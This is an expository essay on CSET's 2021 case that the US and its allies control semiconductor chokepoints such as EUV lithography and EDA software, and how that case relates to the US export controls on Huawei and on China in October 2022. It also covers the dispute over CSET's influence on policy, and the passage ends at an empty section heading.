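# The CSET argument that the United States and its allies control the chokepoints of the semiconductor supply chain

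## Chipmaking and US export controls before 2021

Every computer runs on semiconductor chips, small pieces of silicon that carry up to billions of switches called transistors. Making the most advanced chips takes machines, software and chemicals that very few firms know how to produce. In January 2021 Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a map of who makes what in this industry. They concluded that several inputs to advanced chips, which CSET calls chokepoints, come only from the United States and its allies. A companion brief by Khan argued that these democracies could use their position to limit how China develops and uses artificial intelligence. Much of the argument was already circulating by then, and a US export rule had just cut a large Chinese company off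 from its main chip supplier.

### How a chip gets made

Nvidia, the American company whose processors train many AI models, designs chips but owns no factories. Its engineers lay out circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, because no one could do this work by hand at this scale. According to the trade economist Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, three firms headquartered in the United States (Synopsys, Cadence and the Siemens-owned Mentor Graphics) supply about 85 percent of EDA software. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Bown describes the British company Arm as dominant in this market, but he also cites an estimate that American firms hold 52 percent of it.

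The finished design goes to a chip factory, or fab. A fab that makes chips to other firms' designs is called a foundry, and the largest foundry company is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Intel and Samsung mostly design and make their own chips. Inside the fab, machines coat a silicon disc, the wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch material away, deposit new layers and inspect the result, and the wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. By Bown's figures, three Californian firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, hold more than 40 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan together hold another third. Japanese companies are important suppliers of the chemicals, although Bown warns that little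 is known about competition in that part of the chain. Finally, a contractor, usually in Asia, tests the wafer, cuts it into chips and encases them. This stage, called packaging, needs more labour and less specialised skill than the earlier stages, and it brings in only about 6 percent of industry revenue.

Generations of chip manufacturing technology, called nodes, are labelled in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers are more advanced, though the figure is now more a label than a measurement. Lithography limits how advanced a node a chipmaker can reach more than any other step does. ArF immersion lithography, a form of deep ultraviolet printing, is used for nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm, and ASML and Japan's Nikon sell the machines. Mass production at 5 nm, the most advanced node in 2020, requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

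Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted the companies that had, or planned to have, capacity at each node as of 2019:

| Node (nm) | First mass production | Chipmakers at this node or below | Of these, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 90 | 2003 | 48 | 16 |
| 45 | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
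| 10 | 2016 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

The three remaining advanced chipmakers are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with Intel included because of its plans. High costs explain most of the decline in the number of firms. An advanced fab costs more than $10 billion, so its owner needs huge sales to earn the money back. Newcomers also have higher costs than the firms they hope to displace because they have less experience. Bown cites a study of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992, in which unit costs fell by about 20 percent each time a producer's cumulative output doubled. Equipment makers are similarly protected from new competitors because their machines are extremely complex, few engineers have the relevant experience, and the leading firms had a long head start.

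AI depends on advanced chips because training a model means performing an enormous number of simple calculations, on thousands of chips at once, often for weeks. The key measure is how much calculation a developer gets for each dollar spent on chips and electricity. Khan and Flynn modelled the cost of making a processor with a fixed number of transistors and running it for three years. That cost rises steeply with older generations of manufacturing technology, known as nodes, and the chips are slower. A developer with enough money and time could still train models on older chips, so a state that withholds advanced chips makes its rival's AI development slower and more expensive but does not rule it out.

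### Export controls and the Huawei rule

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the US system for most commercial technology. A control can apply to the item, the destination country, the buyer (an end-user control, such as a ban on selling chips to the Chinese military) or the purpose (an end-use control, such as a ban on selling chips to anyone in China who would put them in weapons). The best-known tool against particular buyers is the Entity List. An interagency committee adds a firm to the list by majority vote if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the firm acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Removing a firm requires a unanimous vote.

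As the bureau explains in the Federal Register (2020), its rules cover goods of US origin wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some foreign goods with no American content, if those goods are the direct product of particular American technology or software.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of smartphones and mobile network equipment, became the most important target of US export controls. US officials feared that Beijing could spy through Huawei's 5G networks, and in May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. The measure mostly failed, as Bown recounts, because Huawei could buy elsewhere. TSMC went on making chips for it in Taiwan, and Samsung could sell to it from South Korea. The American chip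 industry's trade association looked at more than 50 critical semiconductor elements in a 5G radio network and found only three that might be hard to get outside the United States.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to the use of American tools in designing and making Huawei's chips. Its new version of the foreign direct product rule covered chip designs that Huawei produced with controlled American technology or software, such as EDA programs. It also covered chips that a foreign foundry made to Huawei's designs, if any machine essential to the work was a direct product of American technology. A Taiwanese company could now need Washington's permission to ship a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other firms until August, when the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap. The bureau's *Addition of Huawei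 Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applied the rule whenever Huawei was a party to the sale, or when the chip would go into equipment that Huawei made or ordered.

Huawei was TSMC's largest customer after Apple, according to Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020), but TSMC still complied with the restrictions. On its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), TSMC told investors that it had accepted no new Huawei orders since 15 May and planned to ship nothing to Huawei after 14 September, when the grace period for chips already in production ended. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* confirms that shipments stopped.

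The same call explains much of why TSMC complied. An analyst asked whether the company could build an advanced fab without American content in the next five or ten years. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered that advancing the technology that way would be extremely difficult, and that TSMC was not trying. Refusing to comply would have put at risk the machines TSMC used to serve every other customer. Complying also cost the company less than it might have, because demand was strong and TSMC still expected its revenue to grow by more than 20 percent that year. The episode is good evidence that American equipment gave Washington power over a foreign chipmaker in 2020, but weaker evidence of what a foundry would do in a slump or after years of looking for other suppliers.

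Bown (2021) argues in *The Missing Chips* that once the United States had used its toolmakers as leverage, chipmakers about to buy equipment had more reason to choose Tokyo Electron or ASML, and that each switch would reduce that leverage. He also doubts that allied governments would tolerate for long American rules that override their own and hurt their companies. He thinks such controls last only if the other producing countries agree to them and enforce them.

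### Hubs in several countries

The United States had already sought one ally's help in blocking a sale of chipmaking equipment to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*, and the Dutch government at first granted the export licence. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), a Reuters investigation that relies on unnamed sources, describes how the US then tried to reverse that decision. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the Dutch prime minister. The licence expired unused in 2019 and the government did not renew it. In January 2020 the US ambassador confirmed that his government wanted to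 discourage exports of chip technology to China, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The timing suggests that the pressure worked. Still, letting a licence lapse is easier for a government than announcing a ban, and the case concerned only one kind of machine.

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, had meanwhile offered a general theory of this kind of power. Older accounts of globalisation held that trade makes countries depend on one another, so that coercion hurts both sides. Farrell and Newman reply that economic networks grow unevenly. Newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected, because that is where the customers, the savings and the expertise are, and a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Nobody builds the hubs as weapons, but a state with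 authority over them can use them in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or it can shut others out, the chokepoint effect. (CSET uses "chokepoint" for the scarce item itself.)

To use a hub against other countries, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give it orders. Farrell and Newman's main cases show why the institutions matter. The United States and its European allies could force SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that some 11,000 financial institutions use, to hand over information and to cut off target countries. Washington could also gather data on a vast scale from American internet companies, but it had no comparable legal means of making them exclude anyone. US export law provides such means for chips through its Entity List and foreign direct product rule.

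Jurisdiction is more complicated in chipmaking because the industry has no single hub comparable to SWIFT. EDA software and many kinds of equipment come from the United States, lithography comes from the Netherlands and Japan, and the most advanced fabs are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Farrell and Newman write that where a few states share the hubs, those states may need to coordinate. The US government used a hub it controlled to impose the Huawei rule on a firm outside its territory, but it had to ask the Dutch government to act on the Dutch licence.

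Farrell and Newman warn that using this power can weaken it, because targets of coercion try to leave the network. They give the example of Beijing, which began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecoms firm, in 2018. They think the faster danger is that allies come to see American power over networks as a threat to themselves. However, their detailed evidence comes from finance and the internet, and they mention supply chains mostly in passing, so applying the theory to chips extends it.

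### Khan and Flynn's argument of April 2020

A month before the new Huawei rule, Khan and Flynn made the case for chips in a paper for the Brookings Institution and CSET. The paper is an early statement of the full argument and drew on papers each had recently published at CSET.

CSET argues that if the world can support only a few advanced fabs, it matters whether those fabs are in democracies or in China. In 2019 Chinese firms owned 15.2 percent of the world's fab capacity. Weighted by the number of transistors produced, which gives advanced fabs more weight, their share was about 3 percent, but it was growing with heavy state support. SMIC's subsidies between 2014 and 2018 came to more than 40 percent of its revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3 percent for TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

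The growth of China's chipmaking depended on foreign machines. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the world equipment market, and Chinese firms about 2 percent. Khan and Flynn argue that if the three governments refused to sell, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced fabs for the foreseeable future. There was a precedent in 2018, when the United States put strict controls on the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua. American and Dutch equipment firms withdrew their support staff, and Jinhua's new $6 billion fab stopped work.

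They therefore proposed that the three countries stop granting licences for lithography machines able to make chips at 45 nm or below, and presume denial for other equipment that only the three countries and their allies supply. On their estimate, China's share of world capacity would eventually fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, and its quality-weighted share from 3 to 0.2 percent. They calculated these figures by removing all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below, on the assumption that China could neither keep its existing machines running nor build substitutes, which a critic would dispute. The paper's notes also list other kinds of equipment for which Germany, South Korea or Taiwan might have to join the three countries.

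Khan and Flynn wanted Chinese companies to keep buying chips from fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States for peaceful commercial purposes. This answers the objection that controls would hurt equipment makers' sales, because world demand for chips would stay the same, the lost Chinese production would move to democracies, and equipment makers would sell their machines there instead. As long as China had to import advanced chips, the exporting states could also refuse them to the military and the state's surveillance apparatus while supplying everyone else. Such targeted controls depend on knowing where a chip ends up after the sale, but the paper does not explain how an exporter would find out.

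According to a note in the paper, controls on chips may be inadvisable until controls on equipment have limited what Chinese fabs can make, because buyers who lose access to foreign chips will turn to domestic ones. In the following months, Washington restricted chips first. It cut Huawei off from chips in May and August 2020 while Chinese firms were still importing equipment, and Bown's trade data show those firms stockpiling both chips and equipment. The Trump administration did not put SMIC on the Entity List until December.

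## What the January 2021 report measured and argued

Khan (2021) presents *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* on CSET's website as a guide to where "the United States and its allies possess the greatest leverage". The full text, by Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), only surveys capabilities and leaves policy to the companion brief, Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). The executive summary on CSET's page for that brief instead refers to "democratic allies", who would ensure that advanced chips are used safely and ethically. The survey's data can show that Chinese firms depend on foreign ones, but not whether democracies would use that dependence well.

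### How CSET calculated national shares

The survey mostly uses data from 2019 and assigns each firm to the country where it is headquartered. Khan and colleagues estimated the value added of each stage, meaning the part of the final chip price that it contributes. They started from world semiconductor sales of $444.5 billion and divided the total between design ($143.0 billion), fabrication ($248.1 billion) and packaging and testing ($53.4 billion). They then subtracted what firms at each stage spent on inputs. Fabs, for example, bought $66.4 billion of equipment and $29.9 billion of wafers and other materials, which leaves $151.8 billion as the fabs' own value added.

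Some of these numbers are rough because companies that design and make their own chips, such as Intel, do not report separate revenues for each step. CSET assumed that fabrication accounts for the same share of their sales as it does for companies that hire foundries.

A country's total is the average of its market shares across all stages, weighted by value added. American firms come out at 39 percent, firms from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe together at 53 percent, and Chinese firms at 6 percent. The Chinese figure works out as follows:

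| Segment | Share of value added (%) | Chinese firms' market share (%) | Contribution to China's total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Licensed design blocks | 0.9 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Wafers | 2.5 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Fab equipment | 14.9 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Packaging and testing equipment | 2.4 | 9 | 0.22 |
| Chip design | 29.8 | 5 | 1.49 |
| Fabrication | 38.4 | 7 | 2.69 |
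| Packaging and testing | 9.6 | 14 | 1.34 |
| Total | 100 | | 6.0 |

Design, fabrication and packaging account for 5.5 of China's 6 points, and equipment, software and wafers make up the other half point. Chinese firms earned their share mainly by making chips with other countries' tools. Most of those chips were far from the leading edge. SMIC had reached 14 nm, but its 14 nm line could process only 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips (the kind that do calculations) at 16 nm or below.

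### Why small markets can be chokepoints

Value added is a poor measure of who could stop chip production, though it is a reasonable measure of who earns money from chips. Sales of EUV machines were $3.1 billion in 2019, about 0.7 percent of the $444.5 billion chip market, yet no chipmaker could mass-produce 5 nm chips without them. EDA software accounted for 1.5 percent of value, and American firms held 96 percent of the EDA market. A country that controlled only EUV machines and EDA software would have about 2 percent of the industry's value, but every leading-edge chip would depend on that country.

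Investors seem to have seen the difference. In November 2020 they valued ASML at $171 billion and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA at $161 billion combined, although the three American firms together sold about twice as much chipmaking equipment as ASML.

To find chokepoints, Khan and colleagues therefore used a separate test. They rated Chinese firms' capability in each item on a four-step scale from high to minimal or none. A chokepoint is an item in the bottom two grades that advanced chip production needs and that only the United States and its allies make. The ratings are the authors' own judgements. In an endnote they add that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is:

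- tangible and difficult to steal or copy
- expensive
- dependent on know-how that people learn by doing the work
- made by few suppliers, especially where high capital costs and economies of scale keep others out

EUV machines meet all four conditions, but EDA software meets the first one poorly, because customers often install it on their own computers, and others can copy it there. Khan's brief acknowledges that piracy is rampant in China. Access to chipmakers partly protects the American firms. Intel, Samsung and TSMC give Synopsys and Cadence early details of each new manufacturing process, while Chinese EDA firms get incomplete information later, and a pirated program would not include the data for the next process.

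The chokepoints also include inspection machines, advanced tools for depositing materials and implanting atoms in the wafer, 300 mm wafers, and photomasks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine shines light through. Japanese firms held 90 percent of the market for photoresists, and Chinese firms could not make the most advanced kinds.

Among the major types of equipment, etching was an exception to U.S. and allied control. TSMC used etching machines from the Chinese firm AMEC on its 7 nm and 5 nm lines, and the United States had dropped this type of machine from its control list in 2016. Among etching tools, only those for atomic layer etching, which removes material in extremely thin layers, still counted as a chokepoint. The United States and its allies often depended on China for raw materials, since China produced 95.7 percent of the world's low-grade gallium and 83.6 percent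 of its tungsten.

Lithography came first on the list. Only EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines could mass-produce chips from 28 nm to 7 nm. They print a whole pattern through a photomask, while other machines that can draw equally fine patterns do so line by line, which is too slow for mass production. EUV and ArF immersion machines are also the most expensive in a fab. An EUV machine costs about $123 million and contains 100,000 parts. EUV also makes some other production steps unnecessary, so lithography becomes a larger part of production as chips advance. China's main lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), said it had built a 90 nm machine, but Chinese fabs were not using it for mass production.

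### The brief's order of controls

Khan sets out three goals. The first is to slow the construction of advanced fabs in China by denying them equipment, materials and software. If this fails or proves politically impossible, the second is for the United States and its allies to try to slow Chinese chip design. If either works, China will still need foreign technology for advanced chips, and the third goal is for exporters to decide who in China gets them.

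For the first goal, the simplest option is to control lithography alone. Each type of lithography machine serves a known range of nodes, and a fab that cannot get one has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. But China could then put all its subsidies into lithography and keep importing everything else. Khan therefore sees advantages in controlling all the equipment chokepoints at once. China would have to replace many technologies in parallel, and American firms would give up sales too, which might make the Dutch and Japanese governments more willing to join. If the Netherlands refused, the United States and Japan could control other equipment, though he expects these controls to work for less time.

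Controls on materials would affect existing fabs faster than controls on equipment, because fabs continually use up photoresist, while a lithography machine keeps running for years after purchase. Khan cites Japan's July 2019 restrictions on exports of photoresists and other chemicals to South Korea, which put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. Japan lifted the photoresist restriction that December, but by then South Korean firms had begun developing their own materials and looking for other suppliers.

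Khan treats controls on chip design as a backup because they could cost American and British firms revenue and encourage piracy. He would limit them to EDA software and licensed designs for the most advanced or sensitive chips.

The brief compares four possible thresholds for equipment controls. The cost column in the table below shows how much more China would pay for computing if it had to use the best chips outside the controlled range.

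| Nodes under control | Cost relative to 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese equipment spending affected, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
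| 5 nm and below | Under 2 times | None | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

A 45 nm threshold would impose the largest handicap, but SMIC already had substantial capacity at 40 nm and Chinese toolmakers were working on machines for this range. Exporters would also lose the most sales. Khan calls 45 nm the boldest option and considers 28 nm or 16 nm more sustainable. This position is more cautious than that of his paper with Flynn nine months earlier, which proposed 45 nm for lithography.

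### Whom to bind and whom to supply

Khan argues that countries should control exports of an item only if China cannot make it and all the countries that produce it act together. When the United States blocked Intel's sales to China's national supercomputing centres, the centres turned to Chinese-designed processors. When it restricted satellite exports on its own, companies in allied countries began serving the customers that American firms had lost.

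The existing export control agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and Khan expects them to be slow to reach consensus. He proposes a smaller group of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its members would by default deny Chinese fabs' applications to buy controlled equipment, because officials who judge case by case usually approve them. Fabs in China owned by American or allied companies could stay exempt if they followed the group's rules on selling chips.

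Khan argues, as he did in his paper with Flynn, that the United States and its allies should keep selling finished chips to China for peaceful commercial use. He would refuse sales to some buyers, including supercomputing centres and companies that work with the military. His reasons for allowing other sales are partly financial. He estimates that private Chinese buyers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with $15 billion in state subsidies for China's own industry. He warns that cutting off those sales could severely and irreparably harm American chipmakers.

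China spent $312.7 billion on imported chips in 2018, but many of them left the country again inside phones and computers. An estimate Khan cites in a note implies that less than $100 billion of chips a year stay in China. The argument still holds with this smaller figure, which is several times the subsidies.

A separate proposal would require exporters to report who buys the powerful server chips used to train advanced AI systems, which chips they buy and how many. The requirement would also cover later resales, including those within China. Governments could then block buyers who develop AI unsafely, unethically or for military purposes. The proposal excludes ordinary processors and the AI chips in smartphones. Because customers can also rent computing power over the internet, Khan wants cloud companies to check the identity of anyone making a very large purchase.

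This partly fills the gap Khan and Flynn left about where chips end up after a sale, but only in theory, because the brief describes no way to check a reseller's report from inside China.

The AI proposal also fits poorly with the advice to act with allies. Khan says the United States could run the scheme alone through the foreign direct product rule, and calls this the "simplest and most powerful" option. Elsewhere in the brief, he recommends using that rule narrowly because it imposes on allies and is hard to enforce abroad.

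### From market share to power

CSET assigns market share by where firms are headquartered, not where their factories are. By its calculation, American firms hold 33 percent of the fabrication segment, but only about 10 percent of the world's fab capacity was in the United States. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is based on revenue and the second on wafers. In 2020, 20 percent of world capacity was in China, and foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of that. Headquarters are a sensible basis for export controls because they indicate which government can give a firm orders, but they are a bad guide to what would happen in a war or blockade. The survey counts TSMC as an allied strength, while Khan warns in the brief that Nvidia and AMD would be unable to produce their most advanced chips if a crisis cut them off from foreign foundries.

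The EUV monopoly alone gave the allies modest leverage. TSMC first produced its 7 nm chips with ArF immersion machines, which Khan lists as still uncontrolled in January 2021. He estimated that if China lacked only EUV machines, it could still make chips for less than twice the cost of 5 nm ones. Most of what Khan hoped for therefore depended on controlling ArF immersion machines as well.

Market shares also cannot show how long a substitute would take to develop. Khan relies for this on a March 2021 CSET study of China's equipment industry, which he wrote with Will Hunt and Peterson. They estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines, and Khan adds that it might never succeed. ASML's history gives the estimate some support, since the company sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and the technology became ready for mass production only around 2020. But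 a follower might need less time, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have used it. Khan mentions former ASML employees who took its technology to a Chinese lithography firm, and he acknowledges that a surprise is possible.

Khan's historical comparison is similarly mixed. In 1986 the CIA estimated that losing Western chip technology would add ten years to a Soviet lag of eight or nine years. It also found that the Soviet Union had acquired more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs. Khan concludes that stricter enforcement could have made the controls work.

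The argument's largest assumption is that allies will cooperate. For each chokepoint, an appendix to the brief lists the smallest group of countries that could control it. It lists the Netherlands alone for EUV machines, and the Netherlands and Japan for ArF immersion machines. The United States could act alone on EDA software and on the designs of several important processors, but other governments control the chokepoint that CSET ranked first. Washington has some indirect influence because ASML's American subsidiary makes light sources for its machines. ASML and Nikon also had sales to protect, since China provided 15 percent of ASML's revenue and 28 percent of Nikon's.

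Khan answers, as he and Flynn had argued earlier, that fabs outside China would eventually buy the machines. A new fab takes about three years to build, but existing orders would cover part of the gap, so he assumes two years of lost sales. For a 28 nm threshold, he calculates $6.3 billion in lost gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods). He suggests that governments cover this loss with research grants, partly to win over the allies. The weakness in his argument is that Chinese subsidies pay for machines that an unsubsidised market would not buy. Khan concedes that equipment makers would lose those extra sales, but still expects only minimal long-term losses. Their size depends on how much of China's demand came from subsidies, which his calculation does not separate out.

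The January 2021 report also considered how China might retaliate. It rated the danger of China cutting off gallium as only moderate, since most chips use silicon wafers and producers elsewhere could expand. It noted that the United States got only half its gallium imports from China, but some of the rest may have been Chinese gallium refined in other countries. This forecast was tested when China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets between 2023 and 2025. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, records these restrictions in *Chained to China* (2025).

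Khan thought China was unlikely to retaliate drastically against foreign companies, because doing so would drive supply chains out of the country and deprive it of know-how. As a precedent, he cited China's brief curbs on rare earth exports in 2010. Other countries increased their mining, and China's share of primary production fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018. China still processed virtually all the rare earths mined worldwide, including those from the United States.

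## From the report to export controls and compute governance, 2021 to early 2025

Khan's argument reached the US government partly through a national commission and a Senate hearing, but mainly because the Biden administration hired people who had made it.

### The commission, the hearing and the hires

Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to study how AI could strengthen American security. NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chair and Jason Matheny, who also led CSET at the time, as a commissioner. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), which sets out the detailed recommendations, cites Khan's brief twice, first to explain which nodes each kind of lithography machine can reach and then when suggesting atomic layer etching as a further target for controls.

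The commissioners wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to deny licences by default for EUV and ArF immersion machines, to help keep the United States two generations ahead of China in chips. Like Khan, they warned against sweeping controls on ordinary chips. They would have let American firms keep selling powerful AI chips to China, provided the sellers certified that the chips would not be used in human rights abuses and reported all sales quarterly. Matheny belonged to both bodies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

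In his *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* on 17 March 2021, Khan cited both of CSET's January documents and asked for tighter multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He also urged senators to fund American chip factories and to look for ways to work with China on AI safety.

In 2025, The Wire China, a news magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about how the export controls came about. By its account, Khan, Matheny and two other CSET authors, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, had joined the Biden administration by 2021, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at NSCAI. They took posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a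 Washington think tank, called CSET and NSCAI the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

This is good evidence that CSET's researchers helped write the policy, but much weaker evidence that they caused it. Their instructions to work on equipment controls dated from the presidential transition, which ended on 20 January 2021. CSET published its map of the supply chain the same month, so the map can hardly have prompted the decision. Earlier papers might have, since CSET lists a December 2019 memo by Khan on chipmaking chokepoints. But Biden's advisers may equally have hired these researchers because they already wanted such a policy.

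### The dispute over who steered the policy

Critics on the left attribute more influence to the researchers. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that longtermists were key players in the decision to impose the controls. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and many of its adherents fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) goes further, saying the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. It ties CSET to effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good. CSET's main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement.

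Davis's later blog post, *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025), lists other people from CSET in the Commerce Department, including Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt, and says Khan kept a senior post there after Donald Trump returned to office. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says more cautiously that CSET, the think tank RAND and a group around Schmidt appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. It also says Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND.

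The funding and the job moves are real, but they do not show what the officials were trying to achieve. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that the development of language models was a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses to explain. He added that those uses need too few chips for export controls to affect them much. This supports one of the critics' points, that the public case understated how much the policy was about AI. But the danger Chhabra describes is China's military and intelligence services using AI against the United States, not AI escaping human control. He now works for Anthropic, an AI developer that favours the controls, so he has an interest in making them look farsighted.

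Older security concerns explain much of the policy, apart from any influence philanthropists had. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Washington had been trying to strengthen controls on advanced chips since 2018. The Trump administration had blocked ASML's EUV sale and cut Huawei off from TSMC before Biden took office. Support also extended well beyond CSET's circle. The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that China cannot make advanced chips without the technology of a small group of democracies, which is nearly identical to CSET's thesis. But the controls were already in force by then, so the committee's view is weak evidence of their origins.

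Security concerns are enough to explain why an American government wanted to hold back China's chip industry. They explain less well why officials in October 2022 restricted the particular chips that train large AI models, a month before ChatGPT made such models famous. The influence of CSET and NSCAI alumni is most plausible in that choice, even though the rules went against what CSET had published on this point.

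### The controls of 7 October 2022

The administration had approved the plan by early 2022 and was still negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments that summer. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and The Wire China reports that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. The plan became more urgent in August, when China held large military exercises around Taiwan after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island. That month the US government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The full rules followed on 7 October.

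The controls required a licence for AI chips that met two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Computing power was scored by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reached if it could do 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second. Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, explains that this second threshold limited the controls to chips built to work together in data centres and excluded those in games consoles. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to chips made abroad, so TSMC could no longer make a Chinese-designed chip above the thresholds for a Chinese customer.

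For chipmaking equipment, the government presumed denial when the buyer was a Chinese-owned fab producing any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or below
- NAND, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers

The rules also restricted the parts that Chinese firms would need to build such equipment themselves, and stopped Americans from helping to run advanced Chinese fabs. The withdrawal of such help had halted Fujian Jinhua's fab in 2018. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, discussed the personnel rule at an event held by CNAS, another Washington think tank (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He said the rule was aimed at decision-makers and people who work on the production lines, not "the billing clerk", and admitted that he did not know how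 many Americans had lost their jobs.

The table compares these rules with Khan's advice of January 2021.

| Issue | Khan's brief | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Deny all the chokepoints, above all EUV and ArF immersion lithography | Denied American tools, with Dutch and Japanese lithography still under negotiation |
| Node | 28 or 16 nm, as more sustainable than 45 nm | 16 or 14 nm for logic chips, with separate limits for memory |
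| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Could be exempt if they followed rules on chip sales | Licences decided case by case |
| AI chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use, refuse military and supercomputing buyers, record sales | Presumed denial for every buyer in China |
| Foreign direct product rule | Generally use narrowly | Applied to advanced AI chips for the whole of China |
| Allies | Act together with the other producers | Acted before they had agreed |

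The equipment controls closely resemble Khan's recommendations. Estevez said that the roughly 11 tools on the new list came only from American firms, so the United States was mostly keeping to Khan's advice not to act alone where other suppliers exist. Estevez accepted that ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop replacements, but he expected to have an agreement with the allies before that happened.

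The ban on AI chips for civilian buyers was the sharpest break with Khan's brief. CSIS attributes it to the failure of narrower controls. After the United States blocked Intel's sales to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, obtained the processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make commercial technology available to the armed forces, made it even harder to tell safe customers from dangerous ones. Khan's brief depended on that distinction. The October rules avoided the problem by blocking sales to civilian and military buyers alike, but this gave up the commercial sales that Khan had wanted to protect.

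The same people may have changed their minds in office. The Wire China reports that the officials' plan first covered equipment and that they later extended it to AI chips. Their published papers are therefore an imperfect guide to what they later wanted, which weakens any argument based on those papers, including the argument that CSET did not get the policy it wanted.

The rules were consistent with Khan and Flynn's warning against controlling chips before equipment. Allen argues similarly that a ban on AI chips alone would have sent Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese designers, and that the equipment controls were meant to stop those designers from getting their chips made. But in October 2022 ASML could still sell China its ArF immersion machines, which CSET had ranked near the top of its list.

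### The allies' rules and the American revisions

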